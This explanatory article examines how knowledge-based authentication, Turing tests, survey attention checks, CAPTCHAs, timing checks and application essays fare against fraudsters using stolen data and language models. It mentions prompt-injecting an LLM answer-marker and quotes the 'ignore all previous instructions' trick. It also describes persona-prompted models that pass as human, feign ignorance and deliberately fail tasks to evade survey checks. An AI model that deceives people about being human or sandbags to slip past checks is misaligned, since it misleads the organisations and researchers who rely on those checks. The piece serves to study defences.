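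One of Pindrop's cases, at a large US brokerage, shows that someone other than the customer can pass KBA. A fraudster already known to the company called several times a day, changing phone numbers every few days, and asked for password resets. The fraudster consistently passed KBA despite not appearing to match the customer's demographic details. Wire transfers followed, often for tens of thousands of dollars. When the brokerage blocked them, the fraudster called back and pressed agents to release the money.

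### What the auditors and the standards body concluded

GAO's 2019 report came after the 2017 breach at Equifax, one of the companies that wrote the questions. Hackers took records on at least 145.5 million people, including names, Social Security numbers, birth dates, addresses and some driver's licence numbers. Applicants type most of these details into the form before the questions begin, and only addresses are a typical subject for the questions, so the breach did more to help thieves reach the questions than to answer them. Nick Marinos, who led the audit, said in a GAO podcast that the volume of breaches across many organisations had made the questions ineffective.

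Two of the six agencies, the IRS and the General Services Administration, had already dropped the questions. GAO recommended that the other four plan how to do the same. Officials at those agencies cited the cost of the alternatives and applicants who had no mobile phone. The Department of Health and Human Services, responding for Healthcare.gov, rejected the recommendation because it did not think the alternatives were feasible for the people it served. GAO replied that various methods existed and stood by its recommendation.

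NIST's 2017 guidance gave two security reasons for avoiding the questions. Attackers can easily discover many of the answers, and the number of possible responses is small. The invented check shows that the second reason matters far less, since a blind guesser passed at most 2.7% of the time and somebody with the file always passed. NIST also considered the questions error-prone and frustrating because human memory is limited. GAO read the guidance as effectively prohibiting them for sensitive applications. David Temoshok, a senior policy adviser at NIST, went further in a 2019 interview with PYMNTS, a payments news site, and said that the standard did not allow them at all.

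NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) state, in the volume on identity proofing, that knowledge-based verification and knowledge-based authentication "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification". The capitals mark a mandatory requirement. It appears in the general rules on verification methods, so it applies whichever assurance level (NIST's grades of strictness) an agency has chosen. NIST instead accepts methods including returning a confirmation code, signing in to an existing account such as an online bank account, and matching a face to a photograph.

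Under the same standard, a provider "MAY employ KBV" (knowledge-based verification) "as part of its fraud management program". The questions can then add to other evidence, for example by prompting a closer look at an applicant, but cannot establish who the applicant is.

At the call centre in Pindrop's 2022 case, the callers who failed the questions were overwhelmingly genuine, so treating a wrong answer as a warning sign would have flagged mostly the wrong people. NIST requires providers to monitor how well their fraud checks perform and to give applicants who fail one a way to resolve the problem. Monitoring would show a provider whether its questions were flagging the wrong people, as long as it could tell afterwards which applicants had been fraudulent.

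### Who still asks

Federal agencies have been slow to stop using these questions. GAO now lists all its recommendations as implemented, but it asked agencies only for a plan, so that status does not show that an agency has stopped. The Postal Service went further and adopted a proofing method for Informed Delivery that does not rely on knowledge. The Social Security Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs produced plans with milestones for moving towards ending the questions. Health and Human Services changed its mind and supplied a plan in October 2023.

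NIST's standards bind federal agencies and are voluntary for companies. Temoshok explained the difference by saying that a private firm, unlike the government, can absorb some fraud by charging fees or buying insurance. A bank might reasonably accept a weak identity check if it would otherwise lose customers who can't complete a stronger one.

The questions have lasted longest in call centres, because a caller cannot show a driving licence and an agent can ask a question without new equipment. According to a 2025 survey by the research firm ContactBabel, cited by Pindrop, 88% of caller interactions still rely on manual methods such as KBA and one-time codes. The main substitute for the questions is a code sent to the customer's phone, but Pindrop found that 22% of fraudsters passed that check at one large financial organisation.

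*The Authentication Gap*, TransUnion's 2026 guide for call-centre managers, puts the cost of having an agent authenticate a caller at $1.00 and the saving from dropping unnecessary KBA at about 45 seconds a call. It advises managers to assess the caller's phone number and device before answering, a check that TransUnion sells as a replacement for the questions. Callers who look trustworthy would then face little or no questioning, while the 20% or so whose signals are ambiguous would still get "one question, not five".

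These figures come from TransUnion, which is unusual among vendors because it is also one of the bureaus that supply the questions. It reports that 59% of US business leaders saw more use of stolen personal information to pass KBA in 2025. This doesn't show how large the increase was or what the pass rate is. The guide reports a similar figure carelessly. A headline gives a 64% increase in reported call-centre attacks, but the text says that 64% of leaders reported an increase, which would be true even if attacks had risen only slightly.

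### Whether AI broke the check

Fraudsters were passing questions drawn from records before ChatGPT was released. The thieves who passed the IRS's questions 82% of the time did so no later than May 2015, and Pindrop published its 92% figure in April 2022, seven months before the release. In both cases the fraudsters already had the answers and did not need a language model. Pindrop has argued that "in the age of AI" companies can no longer assume that KBA, one-time codes or human judgment will prove identity, but for questions drawn from records that assumption had failed earlier.

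According to a section heading in Pindrop's 2025 report, fraudsters' success rates against KBA continue to increase. The report's published averages and ranges, from 92% at one centre to 53% across ten institutions, can't show a rise or a fall because they come from different institutions.

AI tools could do real damage only where the questions still work. If they let every fraudster pass, the likelihood ratio at the 2022 call centre would fall from 0.50 to 0.46, which hardly matters. At an institution where fraudsters now pass 9% of the time, it would fall from about 5 to 0.46, again assuming that 46% of genuine customers pass. Whether AI does such damage depends on why fraudsters were failing there. A fluent voice may help a fraudster who has the answer but sounds suspicious, though not one who lacks the answer.

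AI can remove three clues that an agent might use to spot a fraudster. The most familiar is a mismatch between the voice and the customer, such as a young man's voice on an elderly woman's account. Synthetic voices and live voice changers can hide this mismatch. But the fraudster at the brokerage passed repeatedly without hiding it, so agents were already making little use of the clue.

Hesitation is another clue, since someone searching a file takes longer to answer than someone who remembers where they used to live. Early speech tools made the delay longer. At a large retailer, Pindrop found callers who used synthetic speech to ask for refunds and took 10 to 20 seconds to reply to each question. Pindrop thought they were people using software to disguise their voices or get round a language barrier, rather than bots. Pindrop says the delay between input and synthetic speech was once four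 to seven seconds but is now almost nothing. A model with the victim's file open can find the answer just as quickly, so response time no longer helps much in telling genuine callers from impostors.

The third clue is the number of calls. A fraudster who calls all day becomes recognisable, as the one at the brokerage did, but software can place many calls in different voices. TransUnion describes bots that work through automated phone menus to test account numbers and find out which details an agent will ask for. It also says that more fraudsters are using AI to coach them during calls, but gives no figure.

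Synthetic voices were still rare in Pindrop's most recent data. Machine-generated voices, which include recordings as well as synthetic speech, accounted for 0.9% of confirmed fraud in 2024. Their share rose to almost 2% in the last quarter of that year and is probably considerably higher by late 2026. In a separate sample of 4,215 fraud calls at nine institutions, 23% showed some sign of voice manipulation, which also includes live changes of pitch or accent. Even so, most of the fraudsters who beat the questions in 2024 seem to have used their own voices and other people's data.

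### Questions about recent activity

One proposed fix is to ask about things too recent to be in a stolen file. Chan and Chan's test set includes questions about which Hong Kong metro station the customer last exited and which cinema he last visited. A bank could ask about recent card payments. The answers keep changing, so a database that leaked last year is of little use, and the customer does not have to remember anything for long.

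The easiest events to remember tend to be the easiest to guess. A commuter who gets off at Admiralty station every evening will always be able to name the station, but so will anyone who knows where she works. A one-off trip to an unfamiliar station would be harder to guess, but she may forget it within a week. Google's researchers found the same conflict between security and memory in questions that people choose for themselves.

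Questions about recent activity also change who the likely impostors are. A stranger with an old credit file does badly on them, but a partner or flatmate does well, as does a thief who has the victim's unlocked phone or can read the list of payments in her account. Bots that test phone menus for account balances are collecting recent facts of this kind. These questions therefore work best when the main threat is bulk fraud using old breaches and the organisation already holds the records, as a bank holds its customers' payments. An agency meeting an applicant for the first time would have to buy a record of people's movements or spending, which would create another file for thieves to steal.

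### Questions that a model writes and marks

Chan and Chan's main proposal is to have a language model both write the questions and mark the answers. When somebody tries to log in, the system retrieves documents about the customer, such as a personal profile or recent account activity, and the model uses them to write questions and reference answers. The person replies in ordinary language, the model marks each reply, and the system compares the number of correct answers with a pass score. Someone who fails gets a new set of questions, up to a maximum number of attempts.

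When asked to write 20 questions about each of three documents, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 both drew disproportionately on the beginning and the end, judging by which quarter of the text each question came from. An attacker who learned this could concentrate on the facts most likely to come up, so the system splits each document into sections and requires the same number of questions from each.

The marking has two parts. The model judges whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. Separately, software converts both into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and calculates their cosine similarity:

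similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two vectors, and the result is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. The organisation sets the threshold for a match. At 1, only exact matches pass and no wrong answers are accepted, while lower thresholds allow more rewording and more errors. Chan and Chan tried thresholds from 0.7 to 1, and they suggest asking more questions to make up for a lenient threshold.

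Their experiment with reworded and wrong answers tested only the marking, since the questions came from a prepared list and were not written by the model from anyone's documents. They did not test an attacker with their own language model and a copy of the victim's data, who matters most for questions drawn from records.

An attacker who has the same documents can use a language model to produce answers much like the reference answers, and the system should accept nearly all of them. An honest customer has to rely on memory. If she gets 80% of the answers right, the likelihood ratio of customer to attacker for a single accepted answer is about 0.8, and better marking cannot raise it above 1. Lenient marking helps her when she phrases a fact differently, but not when she has forgotten it.

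Asking new questions after each failure helps an impostor who has only part of the file. Suppose the system asks four questions and requires three correct answers, and the impostor knows half the answers and never guesses. He passes 31% of the time with one round, but 68% of the time with up to three. For an honest customer who gets each question right 85% of the time, the pass rate rises from 89% to nearly 100%. The honest customer is then only 1.5 times as likely to pass as the impostor, down from 2.8 times. If the system repeated the same questions, extra attempts would not help the impostor, because he would still lack the same facts.

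Using a model to mark answers also creates a new way to attack the system, because an impostor can type text meant to persuade the model to accept him instead of answering the question. The experiment tested only ordinary wrong answers, so the 0.1% acceptance rate does not cover this attack. If the system requires a good similarity score whatever the model decides, the score would probably catch many such attempts, since a long instruction looks nothing like the name of a metro station.

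## Questions meant to show that a human is answering

Online survey companies and website operators trying to block automated sign-ups usually want to know only that a person is answering. Unlike a bank that asks which metro station a customer last used, they usually have no record to check the answer against, so they have to rely on some difference between how people and software respond.

### Open conversation

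The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known check of this kind in 1950. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and then says which is the person. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance. Turing meant the test as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. As a way to check that someone is human, it favors the judge, who can ask anything, follow up on odd answers and compare the machine directly with a real person.

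Judges in tests of older language models spotted the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with newer models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025). They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, the judge had a split screen and five minutes, enough for about eight messages.

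Some models received little more than an instruction to convince the judge that they were human, with some background on the experiment and recent news. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. As a control, some judges faced ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen then ran another 396 games with 205 new participants, replacing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and making every game last fifteen minutes. Dolan (2026) gives the results of the longer games in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

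| Machine | Prompt | Minutes | Judges who picked the machine as human | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 | 73% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 | 59% | 0.69 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 | 56% | 0.79 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 5 | 38% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 | 36% | 1.8 |
| ELIZA | None | 5 | 23% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 5 | 21% | 3.8 |

The last column is the share of judges who picked the real person divided by the share who picked the machine. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person so often that a verdict of "human" was evidence that the respondent was a machine. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) suggests that a model can match people's idea of a human more consistently than a real person who writes formally.

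The result is somewhat weaker because Jones and Bergen chose the persona that had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models, and because GPT-5's lead over 50% was only marginally significant. Judges were also not very careful, since nearly a quarter of them picked ELIZA as the human. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers, mistaking LLaMa with a persona for the human 45% of the time rather than 65%. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* attributes this to shared experiences and details of campus life that students could ask each other about.

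An organisation rarely has a real person to compare a respondent with, and judging one respondent at a time gives different figures from a side-by-side comparison. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment of this kind, in which judges accepted 66% of humans as human and 49.7% of conversations with GPT-4 under its best prompt. Humans were only 1.3 times as likely to pass, so passing was very weak evidence that a respondent was human even then.

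Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because it has far less training text than English and its everyday speech differs a lot from its written form. In May 2026 they had 36 people put their own questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2. The final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and three undecided. Bergen had suggested that models could appear human but might not work out on their own how to do so. In this study, the researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt. It recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency, and warned against lists and constant friendly approval. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, which removed one possible clue.

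Other researchers have run the test in group chats and in speech. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 models into three-minute group chats of four. Participants sometimes took a model for a human, and the team concluded that people leave recognisable but ambiguous traces in such chats. Speech seems harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners correctly recognised 70% of conversations between two people and 84% of those between a person and a machine, so a judgement of "human" had a likelihood ratio of about 4. Voice systems have been improving quickly, so the ratio is probably lower now.

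These results depend on human judges, and a website with a million visitors cannot afford them. Software is a poor substitute. Nine AI models that judged the same recordings were right 45% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports on a study in which seven chatbots acted as judges and identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

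### Memories and feelings

Judges in the American study made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. Questions about human experience were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen think this is because models train on an enormous amount of writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce more of it.

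The Finnish judges had slightly more success. Segersven and Henttonen scored each way of judging from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), counting undecided verdicts as zero. Judgments based on memories, feelings or tastes scored 0.14, slightly better than chance, while those based on language scored −0.35, worse than chance. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 cases and were right in only two. One judge asked what advice each respondent would give to their ten-year-old self. The first said not to worry so much about what others think, and the second recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge took the first for the human because of a missing comma and a slang verb, which Segersven and Henttonen give as an example of how such cues mislead.

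Judges who share an experience may be able to tell when an account of it is wrong. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model used the right slang and got the facts right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. A survey company or a college reading an account of someone's life rarely has such a judge.

A question about a memory the asker shares is a much stronger test. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one member of their team from ten years of that person's messages, then had the person's friends and colleagues chat with two hidden participants. Friends picked the system over another friend imitating the same person in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. But the rules limited conversation to set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper,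 because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would have made the game trivial. The asker can check the answer to that question from memory, but it works only between people who know each other, and only if the model can't read any message that mentions the gift.

### Attention checks in online surveys

Survey companies pay people to answer questions, and some respondents click through without reading. Researchers therefore insert attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "strongly agree" on one line or a question about a paragraph the respondent has just seen. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that these checks were designed to catch inattentive people, not an adversary who adapts. They also caught simple bots, which could not follow instructions. A language model follows written instructions at least as reliably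 as a bored human, so passing these checks does not help distinguish a person from a model.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether a language model could pass survey attention checks. The program reads a survey page and passes each question to OpenAI's o4-mini, along with a persona and the answers given so far. It draws the persona's age, education, income, state and other traits at random, in proportions based on census data. A prompt of about 500 words tells the model to answer in character and to show realistic human limits, but gives no advice on particular questions. Westwood ran 20 attention checks from four academic papers with 300 personas each. The model made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

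No humans took the same checks, but the likelihood ratio could not exceed 100 ÷ 99.8, or 1.002, even if every honest person passed. If one honest person in twenty fails, it is 0.95.

Asking outright did not help either. Westwood used the question "If you are human type the number 17", followed by an instruction for language models to type the first five digits of pi. The model typed 17 every time, as did most of the nine models Westwood tried. It also passed checks that catch people who click at random, never claiming to have visited the moon or to live in an Alabama town that doesn't exist.

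Completing a survey cost about five cents in model fees, and the typical payment was $1.50. Polls may also attract people with motives other than money. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 false respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead.

Westwood does not say that such programs produce most survey answers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated the case and confused distinct risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study whose answer was "not yet". Two of the researchers work for Prolific and a third used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer, but an outside specialist in survey integrity called the work rigorous. Low numbers today would mostly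 reflect how few people have tried using such programs, since the checks would not stop them.

### CAPTCHAs and trick questions

A CAPTCHA asks a visitor to do something meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the pictures with a bus in them. It relied on people being better than software at recognizing messy images. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) reviews earlier studies of how well this works. In one, only 48.5% of people solved a CAPTCHA on the first try. Another found that most methods of breaking CAPTCHAs succeeded more than half the time, and some always did. A third found that bots were faster and more accurate than people.

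These figures come from different puzzles, so their ratios are only rough. If software succeeds half the time, a first-try pass has a likelihood ratio of about 0.97, and if it always succeeds, 0.49. Allowing retries helps both honest people and software. Machine vision has also improved since those studies. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 37 AI systems with 636 people on tasks that included judging colours and spotting objects, and concluded in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* that the two are getting closer.

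Some newer CAPTCHAs show only a box to tick and judge the visitor by other signals, such as behaviour on the page. Westwood's program could enter answers on survey pages that carried the badge of Google's version, reCAPTCHA. Anyone stopped by a puzzle can pay a service to solve it. Westwood did not use these services because they operate on the black market, but that would not deter a fraudster. A CAPTCHA still adds a small cost to each attempt, which deters people who need to make millions of attempts and earn almost nothing from each.

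Trick questions target weaknesses specific to language models. For a while, a popular one was "How many times does the letter r appear in 'strawberry'?" Models often got it wrong because they process text in chunks of several letters rather than one letter at a time. Models that work through a problem in steps can spell out the word and count, so the question has lost most of its value.

Judges nevertheless did best with tricks in both Turing test studies. In the American games, they were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a line such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few did so, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tricks worked or whether skilful judges happened to use them. In Finland, this kind of technical probing scored 0.29, the highest of any approach, but the result rests on 24 judgments and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

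### Whether better questions would restore the gap

Replacing questions as models learn to pass them can mean rejecting more honest people. In an invented example, 90% of honest people and 10% of models pass a new question, so its likelihood ratio is 9. The next generation of models passes it 95% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 0.95. The question still rejects 100 of every 1,000 honest people, but passing it no longer suggests that a human answered. A harder replacement, which 70% of honest people and 20% of models pass, raises the ratio to 3.5 but rejects 300 of every 1,000 honest people. Models will learn to pass the harder question too, and people will not have improved at it by next year.

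Westwood warns that harder language and logic tasks would filter out people with less education, non-native speakers and people who put little effort into surveys. That is a serious fault in a poll, because these people's answers are part of what the pollster wants to measure.

Some researchers have tried the opposite approach, which Westwood calls a "reverse shibboleth". They ask for something that a model does easily and hardly any human can do, such as solving an integral, writing a FORTRAN program or quoting the US Constitution exactly. A respondent who succeeds is probably a machine. Westwood's model declined 97.7% of these tasks and varied its excuses to suit the persona's education. It attempted the integral most often, but still declined it 88.3% of the time.

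The 97.7% is a weaker result than the 99.8% for attention checks, because Westwood had used questions of this type to refine the prompt and then locked it before running the other experiments. But a fraudster could refine a prompt in the same way, and the prompt works for a general reason, which is that anyone able to solve an integral can pretend not to be. A check that people pass by failing at something therefore catches only a model that nobody has told to fail. The persona prompts in the Turing tests also got models to hide ability. Jones and Bergen found that judges were especially accurate when they based their verdict on a witness not knowing something, since the models tended to know too much.

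Models imitating people still misjudge how many questions to get wrong. Asked for US state capitals, Westwood's personas got 74.8% right overall, which Westwood considers too high for typical Americans. Personas without a high school diploma got 30% right, and those with a postgraduate degree got 95.5%. On a standard questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking, the personas' answers were almost perfectly consistent (a reliability of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum). A researcher who looks at several hundred responses together may notice such patterns. They are of little use for judging a single respondent, who may simply know geography well, and a fraudster can correct them by changing a sentence in the prompt.

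### Typing and timing

Websites can also record how a respondent enters an answer, regardless of its content. A person takes time to read a question, moves the mouse in wobbly curves, and types unevenly, making mistakes. Simple bots fill in a whole page at once.

Software can add all of this. Westwood's program waits for a reading time that depends on the persona's education, moves the mouse in a human-like way and types one key at a time, with errors and corrections. Westwood demonstrated these features on a real survey platform but switched them off for the 6,000 trials to save time, so the 99.8% result does not measure how often the program would get past software that checks typing. Jones and Bergen likewise delayed each model's messages according to their length. Because programs can add these delays, a judge can't tell from a slow reply that a human is answering.

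Timing checks still catch fraudsters who don't bother to imitate human typing, and many may not bother. They also catch honest people who type unusually. Someone who dictates, uses a screen reader or drafts a long answer in another window produces text in sudden blocks, much as a bot does. If a website tightens its limits, it rejects more of these people, while a fraudster only has to change a program's settings.

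### People who pass on a model's answers

All these checks treat the respondent as either a person or a machine, but often it is both. A person can tick the box, solve the puzzle and then let a program complete the rest, or can stay at the keyboard and copy a model's answers.

Both seem common in surveys. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes participants who use models for advice, for translation or to do the task for them. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI on open-ended questions. The later version of Rilla and colleagues' paper, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, describes a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may have been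 pasting their own words or looking up a phrase rather than using a model, and the figure misses anyone who read an answer off a phone and typed it in.

A better test of humanity cannot fix this. Even if every person passed the test and every machine failed it, a survey company could not use it to tell whether a person's answers are their own. The impostors in that case are people, who would pass as often as everyone else, so passing would have a likelihood ratio of 1. In the terms used earlier, the test would establish humanity but not ownership, which is what the company wants to know.

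Language models make an existing kind of survey fraud harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes the researcher Litman, who traced many apparent survey bots to people in other countries who spoke little English and answered for the money. Their muddled English used to expose them, but a model can now write their replies.

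Organisations can make relaying less convenient by disabling pasting, repeating the check halfway through, or requiring software that takes over the screen, as some standardised tests do. Westwood thinks that such software is impractical because many people answer surveys on their phones, and it wouldn't stop them from using a second device. Checking identity documents at the start doesn't solve the problem either, since the person who shows the document may not be the one who answers. Employers face the same problem on video calls. A person can also give a program their cryptographic proof of personhood, just as they can tick a box for it. For work that people do alone, organisations can also run the text through software intended to detect AI writing, as colleges have tried with essays.

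Requiring a person to be present still limits volume. Westwood's program can answer surveys all night for five cents each, while someone who copies out a model's answers has to spend several minutes on each survey.

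## Essays and written applications

Colleges and employers rarely doubt that a person sent them an application, but like survey companies, they want that person to have written it. Colleges ask for personal essays because grades and test scores show little about an applicant's writing, motivation or fit with the course. Scholarship committees ask for statements because they award money partly for hardships and plans that transcripts don't record. Employers read cover letters to find out whether an applicant understands the job and wants it enough to write about it.

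Essays and written applications mainly test whether the words and the experience are the applicant's own. A student may use a language model to describe an illness she really had, or write every word herself about one she never had. An essay gives a college almost no evidence of identity, since the name comes from the form. Fluent writing also no longer shows that a human wrote the essay. Two identical essays might expose somebody applying twice under different names, but a model can write a new essay for each name.

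Essays used to provide useful information about students. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) cites an analysis in which the kinds of words in admissions essays strongly predicted the final college grades of applicants who enrolled.

### Costly signalling

Economists use a theory that Michael Spence published in 1973 to explain why a cover letter is informative. An employer can't see an applicant's ability, so it looks for something that able applicants find worth doing and others don't. Spence wrote about education, where a degree can be evidence of ability even if the student learned nothing useful, as long as abler people find studying easier.

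Suppose that a freelance job would earn the winner a profit of $100, and that a letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's chance of winning it from 1% to 5%. Writing the letter is then worth $4. A programmer who has done similar work needs ten minutes, which she values at $2, so she writes it. Another programmer would need an hour to work out what the employer wants, at a cost of $12, so he sends his standard letter. The employer doesn't know how long either of them took, but can infer that whoever sent the tailored letter probably knows the work. A good letter is informative when

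cost to a suitable applicant < benefit of a good letter < cost to an unsuitable applicant

A language model cuts the cost of writing a tailored letter to a few cents for suitable and unsuitable programmers alike. Both now gain by sending one, so the employer can't use the letter to tell them apart. If 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones used to send a tailored letter, a letter's likelihood ratio was 4. Once 95% of each group sends one, the ratio is 1.

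An employer learns something from a letter only if writing it costs the two kinds of applicant different amounts. The cost does not have to be large, and high cost alone is not enough. If writing the letter cost both programmers $3, both would write it and the employer would learn nothing.

### Cover letters on a freelance platform

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. They had a language model mark proposals out of 18 on nine questions, such as whether the freelancer had read the details of the job. Questions about tailoring counted double, and proposals that nearly copied another by the same freelancer scored zero on those questions.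 They measured effort by the time between opening the job page and submitting the proposal, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Even that small effort was informative. When a freelancer spent longer than usual on a proposal, it tended to be better tailored, and the freelancer was more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if they won it. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved the freelancer's chance of winning as much as cutting the price by about $26. Clear English and a professional tone did not measurably improve the chance of winning on their own. This fits Spence's theory, because a freelancer can polish one letter and send it to everybody.

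In April 2023 the freelancing site gave members on certain paid plans a button that wrote a tailored proposal. Proposals written with it scored an average of 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. In applications from after March 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in proposal quality was worth only about as much to employers as a $15 price cut. A high score no longer predicted that the freelancer would complete the job with five stars. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and employers seriously considered a smaller share of them.

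To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers had less information about applicants, so price mattered more, and more able freelancers tended to have higher costs. Employers were about equally well off because lower wages offset the weaker hires.

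The simulation assumes that employers learn nothing from proposals, but the remaining $15 suggests that they still learned something in 2024. The actual effect on hiring was therefore probably smaller then than in the simulation. The model also has to estimate each freelancer's ability from their effort and price.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the launch of an AI cover-letter tool on a freelancing platform, using 5.8 million bids for programming and marketing jobs. It compares how letters changed among members who had access to the tool and among those who did not. Access made letters match the job post more closely, with the largest gains among freelancers who had previously tailored their letters least. After the launch, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%.

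Employers could not see who had used the button, so freelancers who tailored their letters by hand also lost much of their advantage. Employers relied more on the site's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, and the correlation between that score and replies rose by 22%. This favours established freelancers over newcomers. The score may also be a poor substitute for tailored letters, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the variation in freelancers' ability. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, but their data end five months after the launch. The simulation also predicted only small changes in total hiring, and larger changes in who got the jobs.

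Using a language model does not necessarily help an applicant. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Spending time on a letter may still help. Among letters generated with the Freelancer.com button, those that freelancers spent longer editing led to more job offers.

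### Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each included at least five essays, usually of 250 to 500 words. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had received no prohibited help, and from 2023 the statement covered generative AI. The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector, and counted only those it labelled "AI written" with high confidence. The share of applicants with at least one such essay was 22% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. In 2025 it was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic applicants.

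GPTZero's "AI written" label includes applicants' own drafts that a model has rewritten, so the 56% doesn't measure how many stories were invented. The figure also doesn't apply to colleges in general. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* that about 8% to 10% of the text in essays sent to a selective engineering school showed signs of language model use in the year after ChatGPT's release.

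The essays in the master's programme improved, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and by 2025 these gains were about twice as large for international applicants. Even so, after adjusting for nearly 400 details of each application, Isley and colleagues estimated that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for a typical user. They could not rule out that applicants with AI-written essays differed from the others in some way the files did not record.

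The admissions office was not using detection software, so any penalty for AI writing came from readers. To test how well readers recognise AI writing, the researchers gave five admissions officers 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. When officers judged an essay to be human, it was human 70% of the time, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favour of human authorship. When they leaned towards AI, 68% of the essays were AI-written.

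Those 32% are a problem because officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and whether a model had actually written the essay. An honest applicant whose style seems mechanical can therefore lose marks without being accused of anything. The penalty doesn't fall mainly on weaker writers, since applicants with low and high scores on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate entrance test, used AI about equally often.

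### When the model knows the applicant

Software is much better than admissions officers at recognising essays that a model has written from scratch. In *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025), Lee, Alvero and colleagues compared real college essays with model-written answers to the same questions. Classifiers told the two apart almost perfectly, whichever model had written the essay. Giving the model details of an applicant's background hardly made its essays more like those of real students with that background.

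*Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, which draws on about 239,000 essays by University of California applicants, describes the style of model-written essays as closest to that of students with college-educated parents and private schooling. Readers who associated that style with good preparation now see it from all kinds of applicants, so they can infer less from it about an applicant's schooling.

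These experiments show how a model writes when given a question and perhaps a profile. Many applicants instead paste in their own draft and ask for a better one, or rewrite what the model produced. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), which compared 1,000 generated essays with a sample of 1,600 real ones, also used essays that a model wrote from scratch. Its prompt began by telling the model that it was "an excellent college admissions essay writer". A near-perfect score at detecting generated essays like these therefore overstates how well a college could identify AI help in real applications.

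These prompts also leave out the kind of detail that makes an essay convincing. They include an applicant's sex or home region, but not a memory such as the afternoon her grandfather forgot her name. A student can give the model such a memory, or the model can invent one.

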